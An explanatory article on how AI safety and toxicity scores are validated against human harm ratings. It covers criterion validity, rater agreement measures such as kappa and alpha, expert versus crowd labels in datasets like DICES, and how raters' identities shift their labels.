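# Validating AI safety scores when raters disagree about what is harmful

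## What a criterion is, and why harm ratings are used as one

An AI safety score is a number that summarises how harmful a piece of text is, or how often an AI system produces harmful text. For instance, a toxicity classifier gives an online comment a score between 0 and 1. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that a developer sends to a chatbot to measure the share of replies that count as safe. Developers usually test whether a score can be trusted by checking how closely it matches the labels of raters, people who read the same text and label it for harm. But people disagree widely about what is toxic, biased or harmful, so the result depends partly on who the raters are.

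### A score, a criterion and a correlation

The check comes from psychological testing. An employer, for example, gives applicants a test, hires some of them, and a year later measures how well they do the job. Job performance is the criterion, meaning the outcome or judgment used to check a score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes this procedure, which was already familiar at the time. An investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two, called the validity coefficient. Criterion validity is the broader term for how well a score tracks its criterion.

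A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the two sets of numbers have no linear relationship, and at 1 they lie on a rising straight line. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) illustrates a value in between with an invented example of 400 people, whose test scores are low, middle or high and whose job performance falls into four grades. Unacceptable work comes from 47 of the 100 low scorers and 2 of the 100 high scorers, while above-average or superior work comes from 13 of the low scorers and 45 of the high scorers. The correlation in this example is 0.40, which would not be unusual for a validity coefficient in practice. An employer could find such a test useful but would still misjudge many individuals.

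Cronbach and Meehl called validity predictive when the investigator obtains the criterion after the test score, as with job performance, and concurrent when the investigator collects both at about the same time. Concurrent studies suit a test proposed as a substitute for another procedure, such as a multiple-choice spelling test in place of dictation. A toxicity classifier is such a substitute. A large platform cannot have a person read every comment before it appears, so it runs a classifier meant to give roughly the answer a person would have given.

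### The criterion problem

All of this assumes that the criterion is a good one. According to the National Research Council, the implications of a validity study depend first on the quality and acceptance of the criterion measure, and only secondarily on the strength of the correlation. Job performance, for example, is hard to measure because supervisors' ratings are subjective and sales figures depend on conditions that the worker does not control. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) observed that even people in the same job find it hard to agree on how to measure good performance. There is usually no higher standard against which to check the criterion itself.

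Personnel psychologists call this the criterion problem, and they were slow to take it seriously. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that their colleagues insisted on validation as a professional trademark but gave little systematic thought to how to construct a criterion. Their classification of what can go wrong is still in use. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), adapts it into four kinds of bias. The two that matter most for harm ratings are criterion deficiency, where the criterion leaves out something that belongs in it, and criterion contamination, where it includes something extraneous.

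Military training grades can be both deficient and contaminated. The armed services long validated their aptitude tests against these grades, which rest largely on written exams. The grades are deficient if they omit equipment handling, which may be crucial to the job, and contaminated if they reward verbal ability more than the job does. Knowing the test score can also contaminate a rating. SIOP gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee did brilliantly on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more generously, which raises the correlation between scores and ratings without improving the test.

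Harm labels can have the same two faults. If raters see a comment without the thread around it, their labels will be deficient, because they cannot reflect whether the remark was an insult or a joke between friends. If raters mark any comment with a swear word as toxic, however the word is used, their labels will be contaminated, and the contamination may make the score look more valid than it is. The National Research Council warned that contamination does most damage when the irrelevant factor also correlates with the predictor. A classifier that gives high scores to swear words would agree closely with raters who do the same, but the resulting coefficient would be weak evidence that the classifier detects harm.

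Cronbach and Meehl also questioned whether the criterion always deserves its privileged position. They imagined a psychologist testing whether patients who count the dots when copying a dotted figure show "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's ratings of that trait as the criterion. Questioning reveals that the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. In such a case, they wrote, "the criterion is no more valid than the test", and a positive correlation shows only that the two have something in common. When no available criterion is fully adequate, the investigator has to turn to construct validity and use many kinds of evidence to argue that the test measures the intended quality.

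A score can come to be trusted over the criterion that first justified it. Early users of the Binet intelligence scale valued it because children's results tended to match their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would look for an explanation in the child's study habits or in the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl compared this with the thermometer, which began as a stand-in for the sense of touch but came to be trusted on its own because it revealed regularities, such as steady melting points, that touch could not. A harm classifier might one day follow the same path, but it would need comparable evidence before there were grounds to trust it over the raters. For example, it could be shown to predict better than the raters do which comments drive people out of a conversation.

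### Where harm labels come from

Developers validate toxicity scores against human labels largely because toxicity is defined by how people react. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, uses essentially the definition in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" of a kind likely to make someone leave a discussion. No instrument detects disrespect independently of people. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, treats questions such as how funny a joke is the same way, because they have no objective answer. Counting the people who actually leave a discussion would not help with a chatbot reply that no user has seen yet. Asking people to read and judge the text is the practical option, and builders of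 chatbot safety benchmarks rely on it too.

Usually, several raters label each item and the majority decides. If two raters call a comment offensive and a third calls it normal, the dataset records it as offensive. This single label, which later users of the dataset treat as correct, is called the gold label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) examines three large collections of toxic text and finds two that work this way: HateXplain, with exactly three raters per text, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where the number varies. The Jigsaw collection instead records the share of raters who found a comment toxic, so four votes out of five become a toxicity of 0.8. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, models trained on it predict the chance that an individual will find a comment toxic. Many users then convert the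 scores to yes-or-no labels with a cutoff of 0.5, as Arhin and colleagues did for their comparison, which amounts to a majority vote.

The rater pool, the set of people whose labels form the criterion, can be less varied than its size suggests. HateXplain lists 253 raters, yet one of them rated 5,730 of its 20,148 texts, or about 28%. In the Jigsaw data, nearly 9,000 people took part, but a given comment might have 3 raters or 4,936. When three raters decide a label by majority, replacing one of them can reverse a two-to-one vote. The majority label is also the same whether the panel was unanimous or split, and researchers who favour perspectivism, the view that differing labels can each be valid, want to preserve that disagreement.

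These labels will outlast some of the tools that made them prominent. Jigsaw is closing Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Any tool that replaces it will also need a criterion.

### Measuring how far raters agree

A researcher will want to know how consistent labels are before using them as a criterion. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. For example, two raters, A and B, might each label the same 100 comments.

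| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A: not toxic** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 10 + 70 comments, so raw agreement is 80%. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. Each rater calls 20% of the comments toxic. If they assigned those labels at random, both would say "toxic" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of comments and "not toxic" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

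Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for chance agreement,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

The raters' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, prints the same table and adds an observer who answers "no" to everything. This observer also agrees with A 80% of the time, but the kappa is 0. Percentage agreement can mislead even more when a category is rare. Artstein describes a text of some 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 belong to the category of interest. Two raters who each picked out 200, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the text.

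Kappa in Cohen's form handles two raters. Harm datasets often have many more, and few of them label every item, which is one reason to use Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. In the example *D*ₒ is 0.20. For *D*ₑ, one pools all 200 labels, 40 "toxic" and 160 "not toxic", and works out how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ, which is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.322. Alpha is therefore about 0.378, almost the same as kappa. The two can part company on other data, since kappa takes each rater's own habits into account and alpha uses only the pool.

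Alpha can also take into account the size of a disagreement. On a five-point scale of harm, ratings of 4 and 5 differ less than ratings of 1 and 5. For one small table of ratings from four observers, Krippendorff obtains an alpha of 0.743 when the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. A published alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which of these treatments it uses.

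Bland reproduces two conventional scales that give verbal grades to kappa, and 0.375 counts as "fair" on both. He treats the grades as only a rough guide, which is sensible because kappa depends on how common each category is, even when the raters are equally good. Bland gives a formula for a simple case in which every item has a true label and each rater gets it right with the same probability. If that probability is 95%, two raters will agree on 90.5% of items, however common each category is. Their kappa would be about 0.80 if 61% of the texts were truly offensive, which is the share of offensive labels in HateXplain, but about 0.53 if 7% were, as in the Jigsaw data. Comparing the kappas of two harm datasets is therefore a poor way to tell which had the better raters unless the comparison accounts for how common each category is.

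Kappa and alpha measure agreement among raters, who can all agree on a wrong answer, so none of these figures is a validity coefficient. Agreement still matters for validation, because inconsistent labels limit how high a validity coefficient can be.

### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree for three broad reasons. One of them may have made a mistake, such as labeling a photograph of a kayak "dolphin", an example Arhin and colleagues mention from a well-known image collection. The item or the instruction may be ambiguous, as when raters must say whether a picture of a Lego figure with a Lego guitar contains a guitar. Or the raters may understand both the text and the task but judge the matter differently because they have different backgrounds and values.

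Clearer instructions do not necessarily remove the disagreement. Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 texts from each of their three collections, with separate columns for a strict reading, a relaxed reading, and a reading that assumes the speaker belongs to the group the text mentions. The labels differed between columns, which suggests that some of the original disagreement came from missing context. The team had expected the extra columns to raise agreement among the raters, but concluded that they might not. These results are only suggestive, because the sample was small and the researchers did the rating themselves.

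In the worked example, A and B disagree about 20 comments. Kappa is 0.375 whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the reason. More careful raters would make fewer mistakes, and a better instruction would remove some of the ambiguity, but if A and B hold different views about those 20 comments, there is nothing to fix. A classifier that reproduced A's labels exactly would have a validity coefficient of 1 against A and 0.375 against B on the same 100 comments. The coefficient therefore depends on whose labels are used as the criterion, which leaves open the question of what it means.

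## Deciding what the harm label is meant to record

Before recruiting raters, a researcher has to decide what the labels should record, and that choice should depend on what the score is for. The labels could record whether each text breaks a written policy, as judged by experts who know the policy. They could instead record whether the general population, or the people a text targets, consider it harmful. The researcher could also use outcomes such as user reports, appeals against moderation decisions or records of AI incidents.

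### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one rule set by the instructions, whatever their own views. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so the dataset works like an opinion survey. Experts who apply a policy are labelling prescriptively, while members of the public or of a targeted group usually label descriptively.

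If raters A and B in the earlier example were both applying a rule, their 20 disputed comments point to a mistake or an unclear rule, and kappa roughly measures the quality of the labels. If they were giving their own views, the disputed comments may be what the researcher wanted to find, and kappa measures how divided the raters are. In that case kappa can't reveal careless work, because without a correct answer a mistake looks the same as an unusual opinion.

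Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement between raters. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.20. A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. They agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15.

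The short definition made no visible difference, and the group that had it disagreed about much the same posts as the group giving personal opinions. This suggests that raters rely on their own views when the instructions lack detail. A dataset whose instructions give only a definition may therefore be descriptive in practice, whatever its makers intended. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach superior, but they warn against failing to choose one, because the resulting labels neither capture a range of views nor apply one view consistently.

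### Experts applying a written policy

A social media company that removes posts under a content policy needs a classifier that applies that policy, so experts on the policy are the natural source of labels. Outsiders can also read a published policy and object to it, which is harder to do with the unstated views of a rater pool.

But no policy covers every case, and where the policy has a gap, even a prescriptive label records the rater's opinion. The Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples of chatbot replies on which raters, in this case language models, disagreed. Some disagreements came from gaps in the policy, such as how to treat a reply that does not answer a harmful question but shows the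 user how to search for the answer. Others arose because the raters treated sexual content differently, or because some apparently judged the user's request instead of the reply.

A high kappa is also no evidence that the policy is good. The 0.78 in the experiment shows that 20 people could apply the same guidelines to the same posts with similar results. If the guidelines leave out a kind of hate speech, all 20 will miss it, a flaw personnel psychologists call criterion deficiency. *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of hate-speech datasets (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), points out that Meta and X have both revised their rules on transphobic hate speech. After such a revision, an old validity coefficient describes how well a score tracked rules that the company no longer uses.

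### The general population and the people targeted

When a score is supposed to predict how users will react, a policy is only an indirect criterion. Perspective, for example, defines toxicity by its effect on readers, so ordinary readers' opinions are closer to what its score is meant to measure.

As in any opinion survey, the researcher has to say which population the raters represent and then recruit enough of them. According to Röttger and colleagues, capturing a representative spread of views on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. One toxicity study they cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A majority vote can also hide the views of the people most affected. If a slur targets 5% of the population, and all of them find it harmful but nobody else does, the majority label will be "not harmful".

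Asking the people targeted avoids this problem, and they may notice things that outsiders miss. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them. In Patton and colleagues' study of Twitter images, community members recognised gang-related items that social work graduate students had overlooked despite specific training on gangs.

However, it is not always clear who the target is. A text may insult several groups at once, and a chatbot reply with dangerous medical advice has no target in this sense. Belonging to a group also doesn't guarantee a distinctive view. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people rate AI-generated images for safety, found that demographic groups followed similar patterns whether or not an image depicted an aspect of their identity. According to the same study, safety tasks seldom separate the harm raters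 perceive as individuals from the harm they perceive on behalf of others. A researcher who wants the view of the people targeted should ask for it explicitly, because raters could answer a question such as "Is this harmful?" from either perspective.

### Recorded outcomes

Using recorded outcomes as the harm label seems to avoid the question of whose opinion counts. It would also allow a predictive study, because the harm becomes known after the scoring.

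User reports come closest to providing a label for each text. But a report is a judgment by someone who chose to make it, and a text without reports may be harmless or may just have had few readers. Appeals exist only where someone contests a decision, and a reviewer then settles them, normally under the platform's own policy. Most of the very large hate-speech datasets, with millions of comments each, use the hosting platform's moderation decisions as labels, so their labels also reflect a written policy, plus any mistakes the moderators made.

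Incident databases collect news reports of harm involving AI systems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count combines how likely people are to report harm, how widely a system is used, and how often it causes harm per use. A chatbot could therefore become safer and still accumulate more incidents because it gained users. Correcting for this requires usage figures, which are not public for most AI harms. News-based records also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms.

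Someone also has to decide which events count as harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an incident include potential harm that never materialised while others exclude it, and raises the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses a language model for part of this work, with instructions to keep a news event only if harm has occurred and AI contributed to it. The model acts as a rater here, and a later section covers how far such raters can be trusted.

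The classification can change the result greatly. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries describe individual people, so nearly all of the total must come from the other six, which are safety tests and composite accounts. One of the composites draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Leaving out those six entries would shrink the 2025 estimate more than a thousandfold.

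People disagree about these classifications much as they disagree about toxic comments. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. By Krippendorff's convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. When coders could not confirm from a report that harm had fully occurred, they could flag a plausible worst case, and kappa for these flags was 0.58. In one incident, a school's weapons-detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. The team coded this as a loss of rights and freedoms because the student was not physically injured, but another coder could reasonably have chosen physical or psychological harm. *Lessons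 for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) likewise concludes that better definitions and examples reduce the variation between raters but do not remove it, partly because raters have different cultural and personal experiences.

Even a well-classified incident may not correspond to anything a score can rate. Jiao and colleagues' data also include the suicide of a 14-year-old after several months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They point out that this could happen without any single message crossing a safety threshold, so a score that rates messages one at a time could not detect the problem. Incident records can show that a benchmark overlooks some type of harm, but they are a poor basis for a validity coefficient, at least until researchers have reliable figures on how many people use each system.

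### What existing datasets record

Most researchers validate against labels from raters, but it is often unclear what those labels represent. Wang, Caines and Hutchings examined 135 hate-speech datasets in 36 languages. To produce a gold label, 48 use a simple majority, 27 use additional raters, and 8 use meetings to resolve disagreements. Another 9 exclude the items on which raters disagreed. This leaves only the easier cases, so a score will probably look better on such a dataset than it would on ordinary text.

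A single gold label makes sense if the raters were applying a rule. If they were giving opinions, what the label means depends on who they were. But 78 of the 135 datasets (58%) report nothing about rater demographics. The others usually report age, gender or language, and only 3 report political leanings. The survey found no definition of hate speech for 23 datasets and no clear account of quality checks for 69. Someone who validates a classifier on a dataset with all these gaps can measure the classifier's agreement with the labels but cannot tell whose idea of hate speech the labels reflect.

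### DICES: experts and a diverse crowd

Two criteria can only be compared if both sets of raters label the same items, and few datasets allow this. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe one that does, DICES-350, in *DICES Dataset*. It contains 350 conversations of up to five turns, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable or unsafe. The conversations come from a corpus connected with LaMDA, a language model that Google described in 2022. They are still useful for comparing two sets of human judgments, though not for learning how current chatbots behave.

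The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. It removed 19 of them for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. The pool was more varied than usual, but it was not a representative sample of Americans, and 49 of the 104 raters belonged to Generation Z.

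Each rater read the whole conversation and answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, grouped under harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and violations of company policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall label "unsafe". Of the 36,400 overall labels, 60.7% were "safe", 33.1% "unsafe" and 6.2% "unsure".

Google's trust and safety experts, who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, supplied the gold labels. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five then verified the label. The dataset contains no information about the experts' backgrounds.

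A companion dataset, DICES-990, has more conversations, but each person rated only some of them. It has 990 conversations and 173 raters in India and the United States, 13 of whom the team flagged as unreliable. Raters answered 24 questions about each conversation they saw, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. DICES-990 has no expert gold labels, so only DICES-350 allows a comparison between experts and crowd.

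The table compares the expert label with the majority label of the 104 crowd raters.

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% | 76% |
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| **Total** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The two labels differ on 119 of the 350 conversations (34%). Only the experts saw a problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%.

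### Agreement within the crowd

The crowd raters also disagreed among themselves. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used alpha to measure agreement within each demographic group. It used cross-replication reliability, which works like alpha but pairs raters from two different groups, to measure each group's agreement with everyone outside it. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) then used cross-replication reliability to compare each group with the experts.

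| Raters | With each other | With other crowd raters | With the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.20 |
| Black | 0.193 | 0.181 | 0.21 |
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 | 0.22 |
| Multiracial | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.21 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.16 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 0.21 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.19 |
| Generation Z | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.19 |
| Millennials | 0.189 | 0.179 | 0.23 |
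| Generation X and older | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.18 |

All of these figures are low, and the differences between groups are small. To test the figures in the first two columns, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and checked how often random groups produced values as extreme as the real ones. Chance could explain the results for age and gender. Latine raters agreed unusually well with each other and with raters outside their group, and White raters agreed unusually poorly with raters outside theirs, but none of these results remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

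The differences were larger when the researchers grouped raters by both race and gender. Alpha was 0.238 among Latine women and 0.218 among White men, but only 0.114 among White women and 0.073 among Asian women. White men agreed with each other more than with everyone else (0.218 against 0.173), and the ratio of the two figures remained significant after the correction. They chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with each other (0.134 against 0.073), so these data show little shared view among them that a researcher could use as a criterion.

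The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. Latine raters agree most by alpha, but Aroyo and colleagues found that White raters agree most when agreement is measured as the share of raters who gave the most popular answer. This is probably because White raters chose "safe" more often than other groups, which raises raw agreement. Alpha corrects for this effect.

The last column of the table shows that crowd raters agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. Individual labels vary so much that the difference between the two groups' standards becomes clear only after a majority vote removes much of this variation.

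### Why the experts and the crowd differ

Wang and colleagues compared the reasons that experts and crowd raters gave for calling a conversation unsafe. The experts cited bias much more often. Bias related to inherited attributes such as race came up in 24.6% of cases for experts and 11.6% for the crowd, and bias related to gender or sexuality in 11.5% and 2.8%. The crowd was more likely to cite harmful advice, or replies in which the chatbot seemed to accept abuse from the user.

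In one conversation, the user asked an insulting question about the build of Asian people. The chatbot replied that it might not be the best one to ask, and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled this unsafe because of bias, but 70 of the 104 crowd raters considered it safe. In another conversation, a user chatted happily about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joined in. The experts labelled it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the rules vary by US state and an ordinary reader would have little reason to think of regulated goods.

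Experts and crowd raters agreed least about company policy. They cited violations of policy-specific guidelines about equally often, but mostly for different conversations. Cross-replication reliability was only 0.13 for policy violations, compared with 0.31 for harmful content and 0.40 for political affiliation. The crowd raters were answering a prescriptive question without the experts' knowledge of the policy, much like Röttger's group with the short definition. Fuller guidelines might therefore close some of the gap, but the crowd raters would then be applying the experts' criterion instead of their own.

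Other disagreements look like real differences of opinion. On gendered and sexist conversations, reliability between the crowd and the experts was only 0.08, but the crowd's ratings were relatively consistent across conversations. Wang and colleagues infer that the low reliability comes from the two groups applying different standards, rather than from ambiguity or random noise. On conversations with personal insults, by contrast, the crowd's ratings varied widely however the experts had rated them, which is more consistent with ambiguous material. The evidence on particular topics is limited because many of them cover only a few conversations.

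The crowd's majority label can also hide a split along racial lines. When one user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", the chatbot replied with enthusiasm. The experts called the reply unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters and 59% of Asian raters, but only 44% of White raters. A mostly White pool of raters could have produced the opposite gold label.

Wang and colleagues argue against treating the crowd's departures from the gold label as errors, because such differences reflect different kinds of expertise. Experts know the company's policy and its legal obligations, while crowd raters know how a remark comes across in their own social surroundings. Their argument is persuasive for the sexist conversations but less so for the policy questions, where the crowd lacked information the task required. In either case, a developer has to decide which kind of knowledge the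 score should reflect.

### One score with two validity coefficients

The table of expert and crowd labels is enough to work out what this decision does to a validity coefficient. For two yes-or-no labels, the correlation is

*r* = (0.46 × 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.04) / √(0.50 × 0.50 × 0.24 × 0.76) ≈ 0.37.

The numerator multiplies the two cells where experts and crowd agree and subtracts the product of the two where they differ. The denominator uses the four totals. Kappa follows from the raw agreement of 66% and a chance agreement of 50%:

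κ = (0.66 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.32.

A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would therefore have a validity coefficient of 1 against the experts and 0.37 against the crowd majority. It would flag 175 conversations, about 105 of which the crowd would consider safe. A classifier that reproduced the crowd's labels perfectly would have a coefficient of 1 against the crowd and 0.37 against the experts, and would miss 60% of the conversations the experts call unsafe. Someone who saw only the 0.37 would think either classifier was mediocre, about as good as the hiring test with a correlation of 0.40 in the National Research Council's example.

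Part of the gap arises because the experts had a lower threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. They called 50% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd majority called only 24% unsafe. With those rates, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.56 even if the experts had agreed with every "unsafe" label from the crowd. The rest of the gap comes from conversations that the crowd majority called unsafe and the experts called safe.

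The even split between safe and unsafe conversations comes from how the DICES team chose its sample, and everyday chatbot use would produce far fewer unsafe replies. Suppose the experts called 10% of conversations unsafe, and the crowd still flagged 40% of those and 8% of the rest, as it did in DICES. Raw agreement would rise to 87%, but the correlation would fall to about 0.30. A developer who reported only raw agreement would suggest that the choice of criterion hardly matters.

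A score could also compromise by giving the two labels equal weight after putting them on a common scale. It would then correlate at 0.83 with each, the highest correlation any score can reach with both at once. But a compromise may suit neither purpose. A company checking whether a classifier enforces its policy needs the coefficient against the experts, while a company claiming that ordinary users will find its chatbot safe needs the coefficient against a sample of those users. If the second company used the expert labels instead, it could report a coefficient of 1 when the relevant figure was 0.37.

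## Choosing raters: how identity and attitudes change the labels

A company that wants its score to reflect its users' opinions still has to decide which users to ask. Labels vary with the rater's race, gender and politics, and with whether the rater belongs to the group a text targets. Most average differences between groups are small, but some are large enough to change a gold label, and the differences are not always in the direction one might expect.

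### Early studies of toxic comments

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 raters in the United States rate the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters gave their own views on a five-point scale and answered a survey about their backgrounds. They agreed little; Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report an alpha of 0.27 in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Most comments have only about five ratings, so researchers can use the data to compare groups across thousands of comments, but not to determine what a group thinks of any one comment.

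Goyal and colleagues compared three rater pools: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people in neither group. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the team had picked because they mentioned one of the two groups. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. This difference was statistically significant but small. If control raters called 20% of comments toxic, LGBTQ raters would call about 20.7% toxic. The ratio of control raters' odds to African American raters' odds was 0.986, a difference that chance could explain. The pools differed more over threats, where the control raters' odds were 0.820 times those of LGBTQ raters and 0.714 times those of African American raters.

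The pools differed more on individual comments than in these averages. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the LGBTQ pool's did so about as often. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out. Some gaps this large would appear between any two panels of five, even panels from the same group. Of the comments with a large gap, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. This is consistent with raters' identity affecting their ratings, but comments about identity may also be harder for anyone to judge.

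The recruitment procedure may have narrowed the differences. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly, and the recruiting company chose those with the highest scores. The questions left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but such a test still favours people who share the researchers' idea of toxicity.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined raters' beliefs as well as their identities. It found that conservative raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, according to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026). This is criterion contamination, because using a dialect is not abusive. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Perspective also gives higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English, so the contamination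 could inflate Perspective's validity coefficient.

### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

Goyal's pools all rated the same mixture of comments. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) instead chose raters for each post according to the group it targets. They took 2,520 machine-generated posts about eight groups and had a language model write conversations around them, adding 4,302 items. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members then rated each item from 1 to 5. All 828 raters lived in the United States.

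In 27.5% of cases, the two panels disagreed about whether a post was toxic. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement "missed harm" when only the targeted group considers the post harmful, and "amplified harm" when only outsiders do. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, while amplified harm was more common for posts about Black people, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The two were closer to balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Replacing outsiders with members of the targeted group would therefore raise the number of toxic labels for posts about some groups and lower it for others.

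Both terms treat the targeted group's label as correct. That is easier to defend here than in most studies because raters were asked whether the post would be toxic *to the targeted group*, so outsiders were predicting other people's reactions and could be wrong. But raters from the group were also answering for many other members, who may disagree with each other.

Two panels of three would often disagree even if group membership made no difference. Alpha ranges from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, and about 40% of the posts counted as toxic. If each rating were a yes-or-no vote and alpha were 0.35, two panels from the same population would reach different majorities on roughly 18% to 24% of posts, depending on how many are borderline. Much of the 27.5% could therefore come from ordinary disagreement between individuals. The direction of the disagreement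 is better evidence of a group difference, since chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often.

When raters saw each post in context, with one comment before it and one after, the two panels disagreed less about posts targeting Asian and Black people but more about posts targeting the other six groups.

Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested it against the targeted groups' labels for 669 items. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on the targeted groups' labels, 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels, and 74.9% after training on a majority vote of both. The majority vote trailed the targeted groups' labels by only about two items. A mixed panel would have worked almost as well for training, but this doesn't make it an adequate measure of what a targeted group thinks.

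### Intersecting identities and generated images

A pool of raters with the right share of women and the right share of Black people may still contain few Black women. To avoid this problem in their DIVE dataset, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025, *Whose View of Safety?*) recruited similar numbers of people for each of 30 combinations of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. DICES had balanced only age and ethnicity. The team analysed ratings from 637 people, about 32 for each of 1,000 AI-generated images, which were shown with their prompts.

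Each rater said how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group would assign a higher score than a rater from the second. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black over White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
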